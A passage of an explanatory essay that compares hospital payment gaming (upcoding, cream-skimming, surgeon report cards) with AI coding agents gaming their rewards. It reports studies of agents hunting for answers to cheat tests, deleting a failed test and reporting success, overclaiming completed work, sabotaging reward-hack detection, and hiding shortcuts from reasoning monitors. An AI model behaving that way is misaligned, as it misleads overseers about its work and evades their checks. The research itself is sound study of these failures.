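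In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed every copy of the answer from the agents' reach. Nearly every model still tried to find it, mostly on the hardest problems. The agents searched the project's history for the official fix, then its internal storage, and then the rest of the computer. Gui argues that they learned to do this during training, on tasks where the answer was available. Securing the tests after training may therefore stop the cheating from succeeding without removing the agents' tendency to try.

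In ordinary use, serious cases seem much rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2 percent. In one session, an agent updating a set of tests deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. Cheating may also be declining. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) described a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

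### How cheating can spread

Cheating on coding tests can change how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's training program, choosing tasks where those tricks would work.

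The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same time, it began to behave badly in tests unrelated to getting code to pass. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developer's aims. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts, although no part of the reward had encouraged sabotage.

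Standard safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The researchers had more success with a small change to the training instructions, which told the model that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, for example because it would help them find weaknesses in the tests. The model still cheated in nearly every task, but its other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. The likely explanation is that a model learns from ordinary text to associate cheating with dishonest people, so training that leads it to cheat against instructions also strengthens the other traits it associates with them. Cheating with permission does not carry that association.

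This method, called inoculation prompting, does not stop the cheating itself, so developers still need to secure their tests. It may also hide some of the wider problem, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave misbehavior that appears only in particular contexts. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the tricks in advance and chose vulnerable tasks, so their experiment shows that cheating can spread in this way, but not how often it does in normal training.

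Habits also spread in hospitals, where payment reform affected patients outside the program. But those hospitals were repeating the same kind of decision for other patients. A comparable case would be a hospital that learned to relabel readmissions and then began to falsify its research, and the evidence on readmission penalties gives no reason to expect that.

### Code that passes but is not good enough

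An agent that never tampers with the tests can still neglect work they don't check. METR studied this with 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, where maintainers decide which changes to accept. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the tests, so it had little chance to tamper with them or write code just to pass them.

According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), the agent's code passed all the tests in 38 percent of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions in detail, and none was ready to use. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four, about a third of the time the original developers took to do a typical task from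 scratch.

A larger study used the maintainers' own judgment. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of 500 real software problems. Maintainers disagree about style, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 percent of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by that baseline, so a model with 34 percent of its changes approved would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

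METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that adjusted approval rates were about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style, while others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the original problem. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Human developers normally respond to reviewers' comments, but the agents had no chance to.

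The gap shows what the tests miss but does not prove that training on tests caused the neglect. An agent might write poor documentation because it never learned to write good documentation, or because nobody asked for it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. To isolate the effect of training, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one on test results alone and one on test results plus reviewers' judgments, and have maintainers compare their work.

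Newer benchmarks try to measure more of what maintainers want. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, describes tasks for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote their own criteria for accepting a change. The criteria cover correctness, style, the quality of the agent's tests and whether the agent changed only what it needed to. Grading against them is partly subjective, so Cognition checked it with adversarial testing, calibration and several stages of review. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the current version gives a zero to any submission that fails an essential criterion or whose agent unfairly looked up the answer. The benchmark addresses both neglect and cheating, although a model trained on its criteria could still learn to satisfy them superficially.

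Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can fail a different but equally valid solution. An agent trained on such tests would learn to guess the original developer's choices. METR found this problem in only one of 27 issues it checked, so the tests in SWE-bench Verified seem to err mainly by accepting work they should reject.

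### When outcome rewards are enough

Despite these problems, an agent can learn to handle long tasks from a simple test of the final result. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications. The agent writes code over dozens of turns to complete requests. It earned a reward of 1 if the final state of the applications passed every test, and 0 otherwise.

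Many researchers had concluded that such a reward gives small models too little to learn from. Pu and colleagues blame the small number of attempts per task. As in the checkout example, GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all pass. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* attempts contains both successes and failures is

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

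For a hard task with a 5 percent success rate, eight attempts produce a useful mix of successes and failures only 34 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for 32 attempts. The researchers used 32, kept the hardest tasks in the training set, and added a mild penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The trained agent completed 83.2 percent of the standard test tasks, up from 32.4 percent before training. On a harder set that included unfamiliar applications, it improved from 19.7 to 66.1 percent. The score on the standard tasks was 16.4 points lower when training used groups of eight instead of 32, and 1.8 points lower when it gave partial credit for each test passed. The 1.8-point difference could be chance because the researchers trained each variant only once.

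This is good evidence that long tasks do not always require step rewards, but the method needed about 259,000 attempts. The agent made 32 attempts at each of 90 training tasks in each of 90 rounds. That is feasible in a simulation, where each attempt uses few resources. Attempts at software repair used far more, so the researchers reduced the number per task to 16. Another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, still improved from 31.3 to 47.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

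Step rewards can help agents learn more from each attempt. *FALCA* (2026) trained agents to answer difficult questions through repeated searches. In about 66 percent of its groups of attempts, every attempt received the same final reward. Adding rewards for individual turns and longer segments raised the average score from 61.2 to 64.7. The agents also took more turns and ran more searches, which may have been useful persistence or partly unnecessary work.

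Pu and colleagues measured success with automatic tests, the same kind of evidence they used to set the reward. Their results show that outcome rewards can teach an agent to pass tests it has not seen before, not just to memorize answers. But maintainers did not review the repairs on SWE-bench Verified, so the study does not show how many of the additional passes were changes a project would accept.

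## Upcoding: changing the record instead of the work

A provider can also raise its income by upcoding, which means recording a case in a higher-paying category without a matching change in the patient's condition or the care provided. Hospitals can do this because the DRG price depends on diagnoses they record themselves.

Suppose a woman hospitalized with pneumonia also has kidney disease, and her doctors adjust her drugs because of it. If the billing staff used to leave such conditions off the claim and now list them, the hospital earns more, but its records are also more accurate. If instead her kidneys are healthy and the staff turn one borderline blood test into a diagnosis of kidney failure, they are upcoding. Billing for a diagnosis they know is false is fraud.

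In *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2019) call upcoding "bill inflation" and identify it by whether a thorough enough audit would reverse it. Billing data alone are not enough to distinguish upcoding from fuller recording or fraud, because all three appear as more diagnoses and higher payments.

### What one complication earned

In 1987, about 40 percent of Medicare's 473 DRGs came in pairs. Both DRGs in a pair covered the same main diagnosis, but one had a higher price for patients who were over 69 or had a complication, which could be another illness they already had. Analysts then found that among patients without complications, those over 69 had hospital charges only 4 percent higher than younger ones, while a complication raised charges by 30 percent.

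In 1988 Medicare therefore removed age from the rule and recalculated the weights. Healthy older patients no longer belonged in the higher category, so its weight rose by an average of 11.3 percent, while the lower category's weight fell by 6.2 percent. The change affected 43 percent of Medicare admissions.

Dafny used it to study how hospitals respond to prices. For heart-rhythm disorders, one weight rose from 0.8136 to 0.8535 and the other fell from 0.6514 to 0.5912. To show the effect of the weights alone, the table multiplies the old and new weights by the same base rate, the $4,376 that urban hospitals received in 2001.

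| Patient with a heart-rhythm disorder | Price with 1987 weights | Price with 1988 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65, no complication on record | $2,851 | $2,587 |
| Aged 65, complication on record | $3,560 | $3,735 |
| Aged 75, no complication on record | $3,560 | $2,587 |
| Aged 75, complication on record | $3,560 | $3,735 |

Recording a complication had earned the hospital about $710 for the 65-year-old and nothing for the 75-year-old, whose age alone secured the higher price. Now it earned $1,148 for either patient. Patients aged 70 and over made up about 70 percent of Medicare admissions, so hospitals now had a reason to look for complications in most of their Medicare patients.

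Dafny compared the pairs with one another, because the number of recorded complications was already rising before 1988 and a further rise would prove little. The price gap widened a lot in some pairs and very little in others, and hospitals recorded more complications in the pairs where it had widened more. The average increase in the gap was 0.20, or about $875. An increase of that size raised the share of patients with a recorded complication by 1.5 percentage points among those under 70 and by 2.2 points among older patients.

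The effect on any one diagnosis was small. In the heart-rhythm pair, the gap widened by 0.10, which implies about 11 extra complications per 1,000 older patients, worth roughly $12,400 to the hospital. Across all the pairs, Dafny's 2003 working paper estimates that hospitals gained $330 million to $425 million a year, at the spending levels of 2000. The true figure may be higher. Hospitals had no need to record older patients' complications before 1988, so Dafny could not measure the full change among them.

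### More money, but not more care for those patients

Average prices in the paired DRGs rose by about 7 percent compared with DRGs the reform did not affect. Most of this increase, 4.6 percentage points, came from Medicare's mistakes in recalculating the weights. Upcoding added 0.8 to 1.1 points, and Dafny attributes the rest to sicker patients.

Medicare's mistake raised the price of some diagnoses for reasons unrelated to the patients, which made it a useful experiment. If hospitals tailored care to the price of each diagnosis, they should have done more for these patients. Dafny compared these diagnoses with unaffected ones and found no general increase in costs, length of stay, operations or days in intensive care, and no increase in admissions. Spending did rise for diagnoses that mostly involve planned admissions, where patients have time to choose a hospital.

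Hospitals spent the extra money on patients, but they spread it across all diagnoses. Some of the gains from upcoding may therefore have paid for useful care. But hospitals received the money based on how they coded, not how sick their patients were.

Medicare later tried to recover the money its mistakes had cost by cutting every DRG weight by 1.22 percent from 1990. The cut lowered payments by $1.13 billion a year, far more than hospitals had gained from upcoding. Because it applied equally to every hospital, those that had kept accurate records lost money and those that had upcoded kept their advantage over the others.

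For-profit hospitals responded most strongly. Until 1987, the share of younger patients with recorded complications had grown at the same pace in for-profit, nonprofit and government hospitals. Between 1985 and 1991, it rose by 18 percentage points at for-profit hospitals and by about 13 points at the others. The for-profit hospitals recorded more complications in general, and did not concentrate on the pairs with the largest gaps any more than other hospitals did. This fits a former manager's account that Columbia/HCA, the largest for-profit chain, rewarded its managers for recording more complications.

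Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, calculate that the 1988 change allowed hospitals to raise their operating margins by five or more percentage points through upcoding alone. Hospitals with more room left to upcode were more likely to replace their management with a for-profit team. Upcoding can thus spread through the selection of managers, even if no individual manager becomes greedier. Reinforcement learning also works by selection, but among behaviors rather than managers.

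### Were the new diagnoses false?

Dafny's comparison shows that hospitals changed their records while care stayed mostly the same. The newly listed complications could still have been real, since a hospital that can earn $1,148 by listing a complication also has a reason to stop overlooking real ones. Gowrisankaran and colleagues point out that a wider price gap would encourage hospitals both to record real complications more fully and to list false ones.

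Researchers can tell them apart by having independent experts recode the stays from the medical charts. In a study that Dafny describes, Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990) sent a nationally representative sample of records from 1986 and 1987 to an expert coding group. They attributed a third of the increase in the average DRG weight between those years to upcoding, although the estimate was imprecise. Psaty and colleagues (1999) later reviewed charts and concluded that upcoding accounted for more than a third of the admissions in the heart-failure DRG.

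Even a third of the increase was expensive. The average weight rose from 1.13 in 1984 to 1.36 in 1996, and by 2002 each additional 1 percent cost Medicare about $930 million a year. Chart reviews may also miss some upcoding. They compare the claim with the chart, so if a doctor exaggerates an illness in the chart, the reviewers will probably agree with the claim.

Medicare paid about $2,000 more for certain respiratory infections than for ordinary pneumonia, and the two are often hard to distinguish. In *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, Silverman and Skinner (2001) tracked the share of these patients that hospitals put in the most expensive category. Between 1989 and 1996, that share rose by 10 percentage points at nonprofit hospitals, 23 points at for-profit hospitals and 37 points at hospitals that had converted to for-profit ownership.

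The measure fell significantly after 1996, when upcoding brought lawsuits and bad publicity. Lawsuits don't make patients healthier, so at least part of the earlier rise probably did not reflect sicker patients. Out of fear, some hospitals may also have stopped claiming the higher price for patients who qualified for it. Ownership did not fully explain upcoding, since nonprofit hospitals in areas with many for-profit competitors were almost as likely to upcode as those competitors.

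More recent evidence suggests that hospitals recorded complications more fully. In late 2007 Medicare tightened its definition of a complication, so a chronic illness alone usually no longer counted. Among 2006 admissions, 77.7 percent had a qualifying complication under the old definition and 40.3 percent under the new one. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that wider price gaps led hospitals to report more complications before this reform but not after it.

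After the reform, hospitals that already had electronic medical records put a larger share of patients in the higher-paid categories, by 1.64 percentage points relative to other hospitals. The software might have helped them inflate their bills, or find and document real illnesses. To separate these explanations, the researchers looked at complications that Medicare began to penalize in 2008, such as urinary infections that patients catch from a catheter in the hospital. Hospitals with electronic records reported more of these complications, even though reporting one lowers the payment and a hospital that wanted to inflate its bills would leave it out.

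This is good evidence that electronic records mainly made documentation easier, although some of these hospitals may still have upcoded. Accurate records can also be expensive for the payer. If every hospital had coded as the early adopters did, Medicare would have paid about $1.04 billion more a year, which its budget for the reform had not included.

### A price for every diagnosis

In Medicare Advantage, a new diagnosis can raise an insurer's payment for a member even if nobody treats the condition that year. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), from a health-policy research organization, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His plan receives $12,000 a year for a member of average health. Medicare adds up points for his age, sex and illnesses, and then calculates

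payment = $12,000 × (points ÷ 1.067) × (1 − 0.059)

Dividing by 1.067 keeps the average score at 1. The last term is a 5.9 percent cut that Congress requires for every plan, because plans record more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare do. The man has 1.034 points, so his plan is paid $10,943. If the plan searches his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, he gets another 0.186 points and the payment rises to $12,911.

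Even if the man really is obese, the payment can be too high. Medicare estimates the price of each diagnosis from patients in traditional Medicare, where doctors have little reason to list every condition. If those doctors record obesity mainly when it causes expensive problems, the price will reflect the cost of severe cases, and a plan that also records mild cases will receive the same amount for them. A payer can therefore overpay even when the records are accurate, if it set its prices using less complete ones.

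The insurer collects the money, but doctors record most of the diagnoses. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) found that plans coded more intensively when the insurer and its doctors were more closely integrated, which suggests that other insurers have trouble getting doctors to record as much as the insurers would like. The paper estimates that upcoding in Medicare Advantage costs the public billions of dollars.

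MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the latest official estimate, projects that Medicare will pay $76 billion, or 14 percent, more for Medicare Advantage members this year than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Coding accounts for $22 billion of this. Another $57 billion comes from people who join these plans tending to cost less than their scores predict, and other factors reduce the total by about $3 billion.

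MedPAC attributes the extra diagnoses to more comprehensive records, fraudulent data and other causes, and says that these often can't be separated with the available data. The $22 billion is therefore not an estimate of fraud, or even of upcoding as an auditor would define it. MedPAC estimates that members' scores are about 10 percent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, and still about 4 percent higher after the required cut.

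The cut has the same weakness as Medicare's 1990 correction for hospitals, because its rate is the same however much extra coding a plan does. In 2024, 16 percent of members belonged to plans whose extra coding was too small to justify a 5.9 percent reduction, so those plans lost money from the cut. Eight insurers coded more than 20 percent above the level of traditional Medicare and kept most of the gain. Plans can spend that money on extra benefits that attract members, so an insurer that records fewer diagnoses may also lose customers.

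### The insurers' reply

Insurers dispute these figures. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC - with a grain of salt*, a memo from the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that put the excess from coding at only 1.5 to 2 percent, compared with an earlier MedPAC estimate of 10 percent. KFF explains that the two estimates measure different things. Both are for 2022, but the lower one assumes Medicare was already using its current scoring model, which gives less weight to some diagnoses that plans record especially often. MedPAC's figure of 4 percent for 2026 also uses the current model, and four more years of growth in coding could explain why it is higher than 1.5 to 2 percent.

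The lower estimate also applies the new model to records that insurers produced under the old one. Insurers have since had time to learn which diagnoses now raise their payments. In *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) therefore recommend studying how insurers' responses might undermine the new model.

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, made another argument in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025). It took CMS's decision to leave the cut at the legal minimum of 5.9 percent as a sign that the agency did not believe MedPAC's higher estimates. But CMS has never set the cut above the minimum, so leaving it there is weak evidence about the true amount of coding.

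Better Medicare Alliance (2026) also objects that MedPAC's comparison leaves out the extra benefits, lower out-of-pocket costs and coordinated care that members receive. These matter for judging whether the program is worth its price, but they do not show that a member's recorded diagnoses justify the payment.

From 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses that a plan finds by searching medical records unless they are linked to a visit with a doctor or other provider. CMS expects this to lower average payments by 1.5 percent. KFF suggests the effect could be smaller, because insurers may try harder to link each diagnosis to a visit. In 2022, about two-thirds of the diagnoses that plans added from record searches were already linked to one.

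### When an AI agent writes its own record

An AI agent can upcode only if it writes part of the record that determines its reward. A coding agent rewarded by automatic tests usually does not write any of that record. Editing the tests is a different kind of cheating because it changes the measure, whereas upcoding gives a false description of the case to a measure that works as intended.

A developer could make upcoding possible by asking the agent to label the difficulty of its task and basing the reward on the label. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, or 1.5 if the agent has labeled the task as hard. The agent attempts the checkout repair four times and writes the same working code each time, but labels the task as hard in only two attempts. The rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. GRPO therefore gives the attempts with the hard label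 an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the model learns to label its tasks as hard. The developer could prevent this by estimating difficulty without the agent's input, for instance from how often other models pass the tests.

The agent's report of its own work is a more common opening. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting false reports, compares two yes-or-no judgments, which can be written as

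*E* = 1 if the agent's recorded actions support the conclusion that it completed the task, and 0 if not

*R* = 1 if its final report says or strongly implies that it did, and 0 if not

The report is unfaithful when *R* is greater than *E*, like a hospital record that lists a complication the patient does not have. When *E* is greater than *R*, the agent has done work it did not report, like a hospital that leaves a real complication off the bill. An agent that could not open a file and guessed its contents can still be faithful, as long as it discloses this in the report.

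AI agents often make false reports in tests. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review sets of files, and in 67.9 percent of runs they left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, between 59 and 96 percent of these runs ended with a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that overclaimed were also more likely than agents that opened every file to miss defects the researchers had planted.

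Some false reports look more like mistakes than attempts to deceive. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. But it had put the work in a different branch (a separate copy of the code) from the one the user's request would use. The agent may not have noticed, just as a billing clerk can misread a chart. Both errors mislead people who rely on the record, whatever the intention.

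How the work is divided may also affect false reporting. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), researchers took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The share of false completion reports rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent across nine deployments, although the task was no closer to completion. The agents may have been reporting that their own part was over. Because the researchers made both changes together, the result does not show which mattered more.

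### If a judge believes the report

These studies measure how often agents' reports are false, but not whether rewarding good reports caused the false ones. Training could plausibly cause them if the developer used another AI model to judge success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents on AppWorld, the simulated applications that Pu and colleagues used. Among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished, 75.8 percent of failures came with a false claim of success. AI judges that read the agents' trajectories tended to treat long, complex sequences of actions as evidence of success, even when the agent had only looked up information and changed nothing.

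Suppose such a judge gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, but accepts a false claim of success one time in four. An agent that fails scores 0 if it admits the failure and an average of 0.25 if it claims success, so training on these scores would favor the false claim. A judge could also become less reliable during training, for the same reason that Medicare overpays for some accurate diagnoses. If the developer tested the judge on reports written when nothing depended on them, it may give too much credit once agents learn what kind of report scores well.

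### A penalty on written reasoning

The most direct evidence that a reward can change an AI model's record concerns the model's visible reasoning, the text it writes before it acts or answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalized a model for signs of shortcuts in this text. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results.

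During training, features typical of reward hacking became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who counted only the words would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The model would still mention most of its shortcuts, but a monitor that relied on the model's reasoning would miss about four times as many as before.

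Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that assigned the penalty. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The evidence is thin, because the run was small and did not produce any model that Google released, and one comparison cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. The false-report studies do not help here, because they did not test what happens when a report counts toward the reward.

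The model's behavior is more like that of a hospital hiding an infection it caused than one inventing a complication to earn a higher price. Yet hospitals with electronic records reported more of the complications that Medicare penalized. Medicare required them to document whether each condition was already present when the patient arrived, and the chart contained evidence that someone else could check. A shortcut may leave traces in a model's code, but there is no independent record to check the model's written reasoning against. The reasoning is a more useful record if the developer reads it without rewarding or penalizing its content, much as diagnoses in traditional Medicare are a fairer guide to patients' health where doctors earn nothing extra by adding them.

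## Cream-skimming: choosing the easy cases

A hospital that keeps accurate records and files honest claims can still raise its profit by choosing which patients to treat. Cream-skimming means taking cases that are easy or cost little to treat relative to what the hospital is paid, and avoiding the others. The patients it admits may get excellent care, but the people it harms are hard to find in its records because they went elsewhere or weren't treated.

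### Two patients at one price

A hospital might receive $22,000 for a hip replacement and the 90 days of recovery after it. One patient is 68 and fit, and her care costs $17,000. Another is 84, has diabetes and lives alone. She needs weeks in a nursing facility, so her care costs $27,000. A hospital that treats 50 patients of each kind breaks even. If it treats 60 of the first kind and 40 of the second, it makes a profit of $100,000 without changing anyone's care.

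Risk adjustment narrows the gap by setting a higher price for patients whose recorded age and illnesses predict higher costs.

| Patient | Cost | Profit at one price of $22,000 | Adjusted price | Profit at adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, aged 68 | $17,000 | +$5,000 | $18,500 | +$1,500 |
| Frail, aged 84 | $27,000 | −$5,000 | $25,500 | −$1,500 |

Under the adjusted price, the same shift in patients earns the hospital $30,000. Some of the gap remains because the price is an average for everyone with a similar record, and the record does not show that this patient lives alone, so the hospital can still prefer an 84-year-old with diabetes whose daughter lives next door.

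Providers can also select patients without turning them away. In *Creaming, Skimping and Dumping*, Ellis (1998) modeled two providers competing for patients and distinguished three strategies. Creaming is giving low-cost patients too many services, as the hospital in the example would if it offered the fit woman extra exercise classes to attract her. Skimping is giving high-cost patients too few services, such as by cutting the frail woman's therapy. Dumping is explicitly avoiding high-cost patients, such as by claiming to have no free beds for her. Skimping saves money on the expensive patients who stay and may also persuade others to go elsewhere.

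In Ellis's model, cost reimbursement leads providers to give too many services to all patients. Under a fixed price, they give too many services to mild cases to attract them (creaming) and too few to severe ones (skimping). Whenever providers turn away severe cases (dumping), they also skimp on the severe cases they accept. A payer that catches a hospital refusing its most expensive patients should therefore also check how it treats the expensive patients it accepts. A rule against refusing patients would not prevent creaming or skimping.

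### Report cards for heart surgeons

Providers may also select patients to protect their reputations. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, which reroutes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, when Pennsylvania began publishing both. The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, so a death counted less against a surgeon if the patient's recorded condition had made it likely.

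*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even when results are adjusted for how sick patients are. A surgeon can see things the database does not record, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is. A weak surgeon can look almost as good as a strong one by operating on healthier patients, whose results depend less on skill. Results for sick patients also vary more, so even if the adjustment is right on average, a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation.

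Selection also makes the published death rate misleading. If a surgeon has 80 patients who each have a 2 percent risk of dying and 20 who each have a 10 percent risk, the expected death rate is 3.6 percent. Refusing half of the high-risk group lowers it to 2.9 percent without improving anyone's care. Risk adjustment corrects for this only if the database shows which patients were at high risk.

Dranove and colleagues therefore studied Medicare patients who had had a heart attack, whether or not they then had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little chance to choose these patients. The study covered about 1.77 million of them from 1987 to 1994 and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. The researchers measured how sick patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year.

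| Patients | Average hospital spending in the year before, 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass, three neighboring states | $5,015 | $4,934 | −1.6% |
| Bypass, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

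The health of heart-attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but in the two states with report cards, the patients who had bypass surgery were healthier than before. More heart-attack patients had bypass surgery there than expected from the trend elsewhere, and the whole increase was among people who had not been in the hospital the year before. Sicker patients did not have more bypasses, and their rate of angioplasty, in which a doctor opens the artery with a balloon, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points from a base of 8.8 percent.

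The share of patients who returned to the hospital with heart failure rose by 2.3 percentage points more among sicker patients than among healthier ones. Deaths among sicker patients rose significantly in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in their first years.

### How strong is the evidence against the surgeons?

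The drop in procedures cannot fully explain the harm to sicker patients, even if each missing procedure would have prevented one return with heart failure. The researchers estimate that, for every 100 sicker patients, report cards led to 1.3 to 1.9 fewer bypasses and angioplasties but about 2.1 more patients returning with heart failure. They suggest that delays in treatment and changes in care that they could not observe also contributed. A separate trend in the two states' patients is another possible explanation, but the increase in heart failure remained when the researchers allowed for such a trend and when they compared the two states only with their neighbors.

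Spending in the previous year is also a crude measure of risk. A man with dangerously narrow arteries may never have been in a hospital, while a woman who broke her leg last year may have a strong heart. The data show that bypass patients had lower past medical spending after the report cards, but they don't show which patients surgeons refused.

Patients also respond to report cards, which makes selection by surgeons hard to isolate, as Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) notes. *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?* (Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues, 2010) reports that poorly rated and unrated surgeons in Pennsylvania lost patients. But patients switching surgeons within a state cannot make that state's bypass patients healthier as a group. Patients' choices could explain the whole change in the group's health only if some sick people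 decided against surgery or left the state.

Some of the sorting may have been useful. Teaching hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania began to treat sicker heart-attack patients after the report cards appeared. If those hospitals are better at difficult cases, the sicker patients benefit from going there.

An earlier study, *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998), was more favorable to the report cards. It examined whether older New Yorkers had lost access to surgery. The share who left the state for a bypass fell from 12.5 to 11.3 percent between 1987 and 1992, and an older patient's chance of having the operation rose. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33 percent, compared with 19 percent nationwide. Dranove and colleagues also found a fall in deaths among surgery patients alone, but attributed it to the healthier mix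 of patients. Sicker patients could still have lost access despite the rise in operations, if the additional operations went to healthier patients.

Doctors' own accounts support the claim that surgeons selected healthier patients. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reports modest improvements in some outcomes but still lists avoidance of high-risk cases as a side effect of publishing results.

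Surgeons therefore probably selected easier cases, but the effect on patients' health is less certain. The study covered at most the first four years of the report cards, and over a longer period weak surgeons might have improved or stopped operating. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness, not only those who have an operation, so that patients whom surgeons refuse still count.

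### Little sign of selection under CJR

A hospital in CJR, Medicare's trial of per-episode payment for joint replacements, also had a reason to avoid patients who would need expensive rehabilitation. *Voluntary Regulation* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2021) looked for signs of this avoidance during the first two years, when participation was compulsory. The program did not measurably change the rate of qualifying operations or the average number of recorded conditions per patient, which was 2.4 from a list of 31.

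CJR's risk adjustment was simple. Each hospital had four target prices, depending on whether the patient was in DRG 469 or 470 and had a broken hip or not. This at least removed much of the reason to avoid patients with broken hips, who are easy to recognize and expensive to treat.

Einav and colleagues suggest another reason for the lack of selection. The program covered whole metropolitan areas, so a doctor who wanted to send an expensive patient to a hospital outside the program would usually have had to send them far away. Sending patients outside the program became easier when participation turned voluntary in some areas, but the researchers found no clear evidence that doctors did so in the first year. However, they cite a study by Alexander of a different voluntary program, in which doctors directed patients to particular hospitals to increase revenue.

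A count of illnesses cannot show whether hospitals avoided people who live alone or have stairs at home. There is therefore good evidence that hospitals did not select patients by recorded illness, but weaker evidence that they did not select by the personal circumstances that affect the cost of recovery.

### When hospitals choose the payment rule

In 2018, hospitals in 33 of the 67 CJR areas could choose whether to remain in the program, and 73 of the 279 hospitals with this choice stayed. This kind of selection by providers can cost Medicare money even if hospitals treat every patient who arrives.

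In simplified form, a hospital's gain from staying is

(target price − usual bills) + savings − cost of achieving the savings

In the paper's terms, a hospital selects on levels if it stays because its usual bills are below the target, and on slopes if it stays because it can reduce its bills. Suppose the target is $24,000. A hospital whose bills already average $23,000 gains $1,000 per patient by staying, even if it changes nothing. Another hospital's bills average $25,500, and it could cut them by $1,000 at a cost of $200. Its bills would still be $500 above the target, so it would lose $700 per patient by staying, and it leaves. Medicare is left with the hospital that saves nothing and misses the reduction in waste that the other would have made.

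CJR's target prices encouraged this kind of selection. In the first two years, a hospital's target was based two-thirds on its own past bills and one-third on its region's. By the last two years of the original plan, the target would be based entirely on the region's bills. A hospital that was cheaper than its neighbors could therefore expect a growing bonus without changing what it did.

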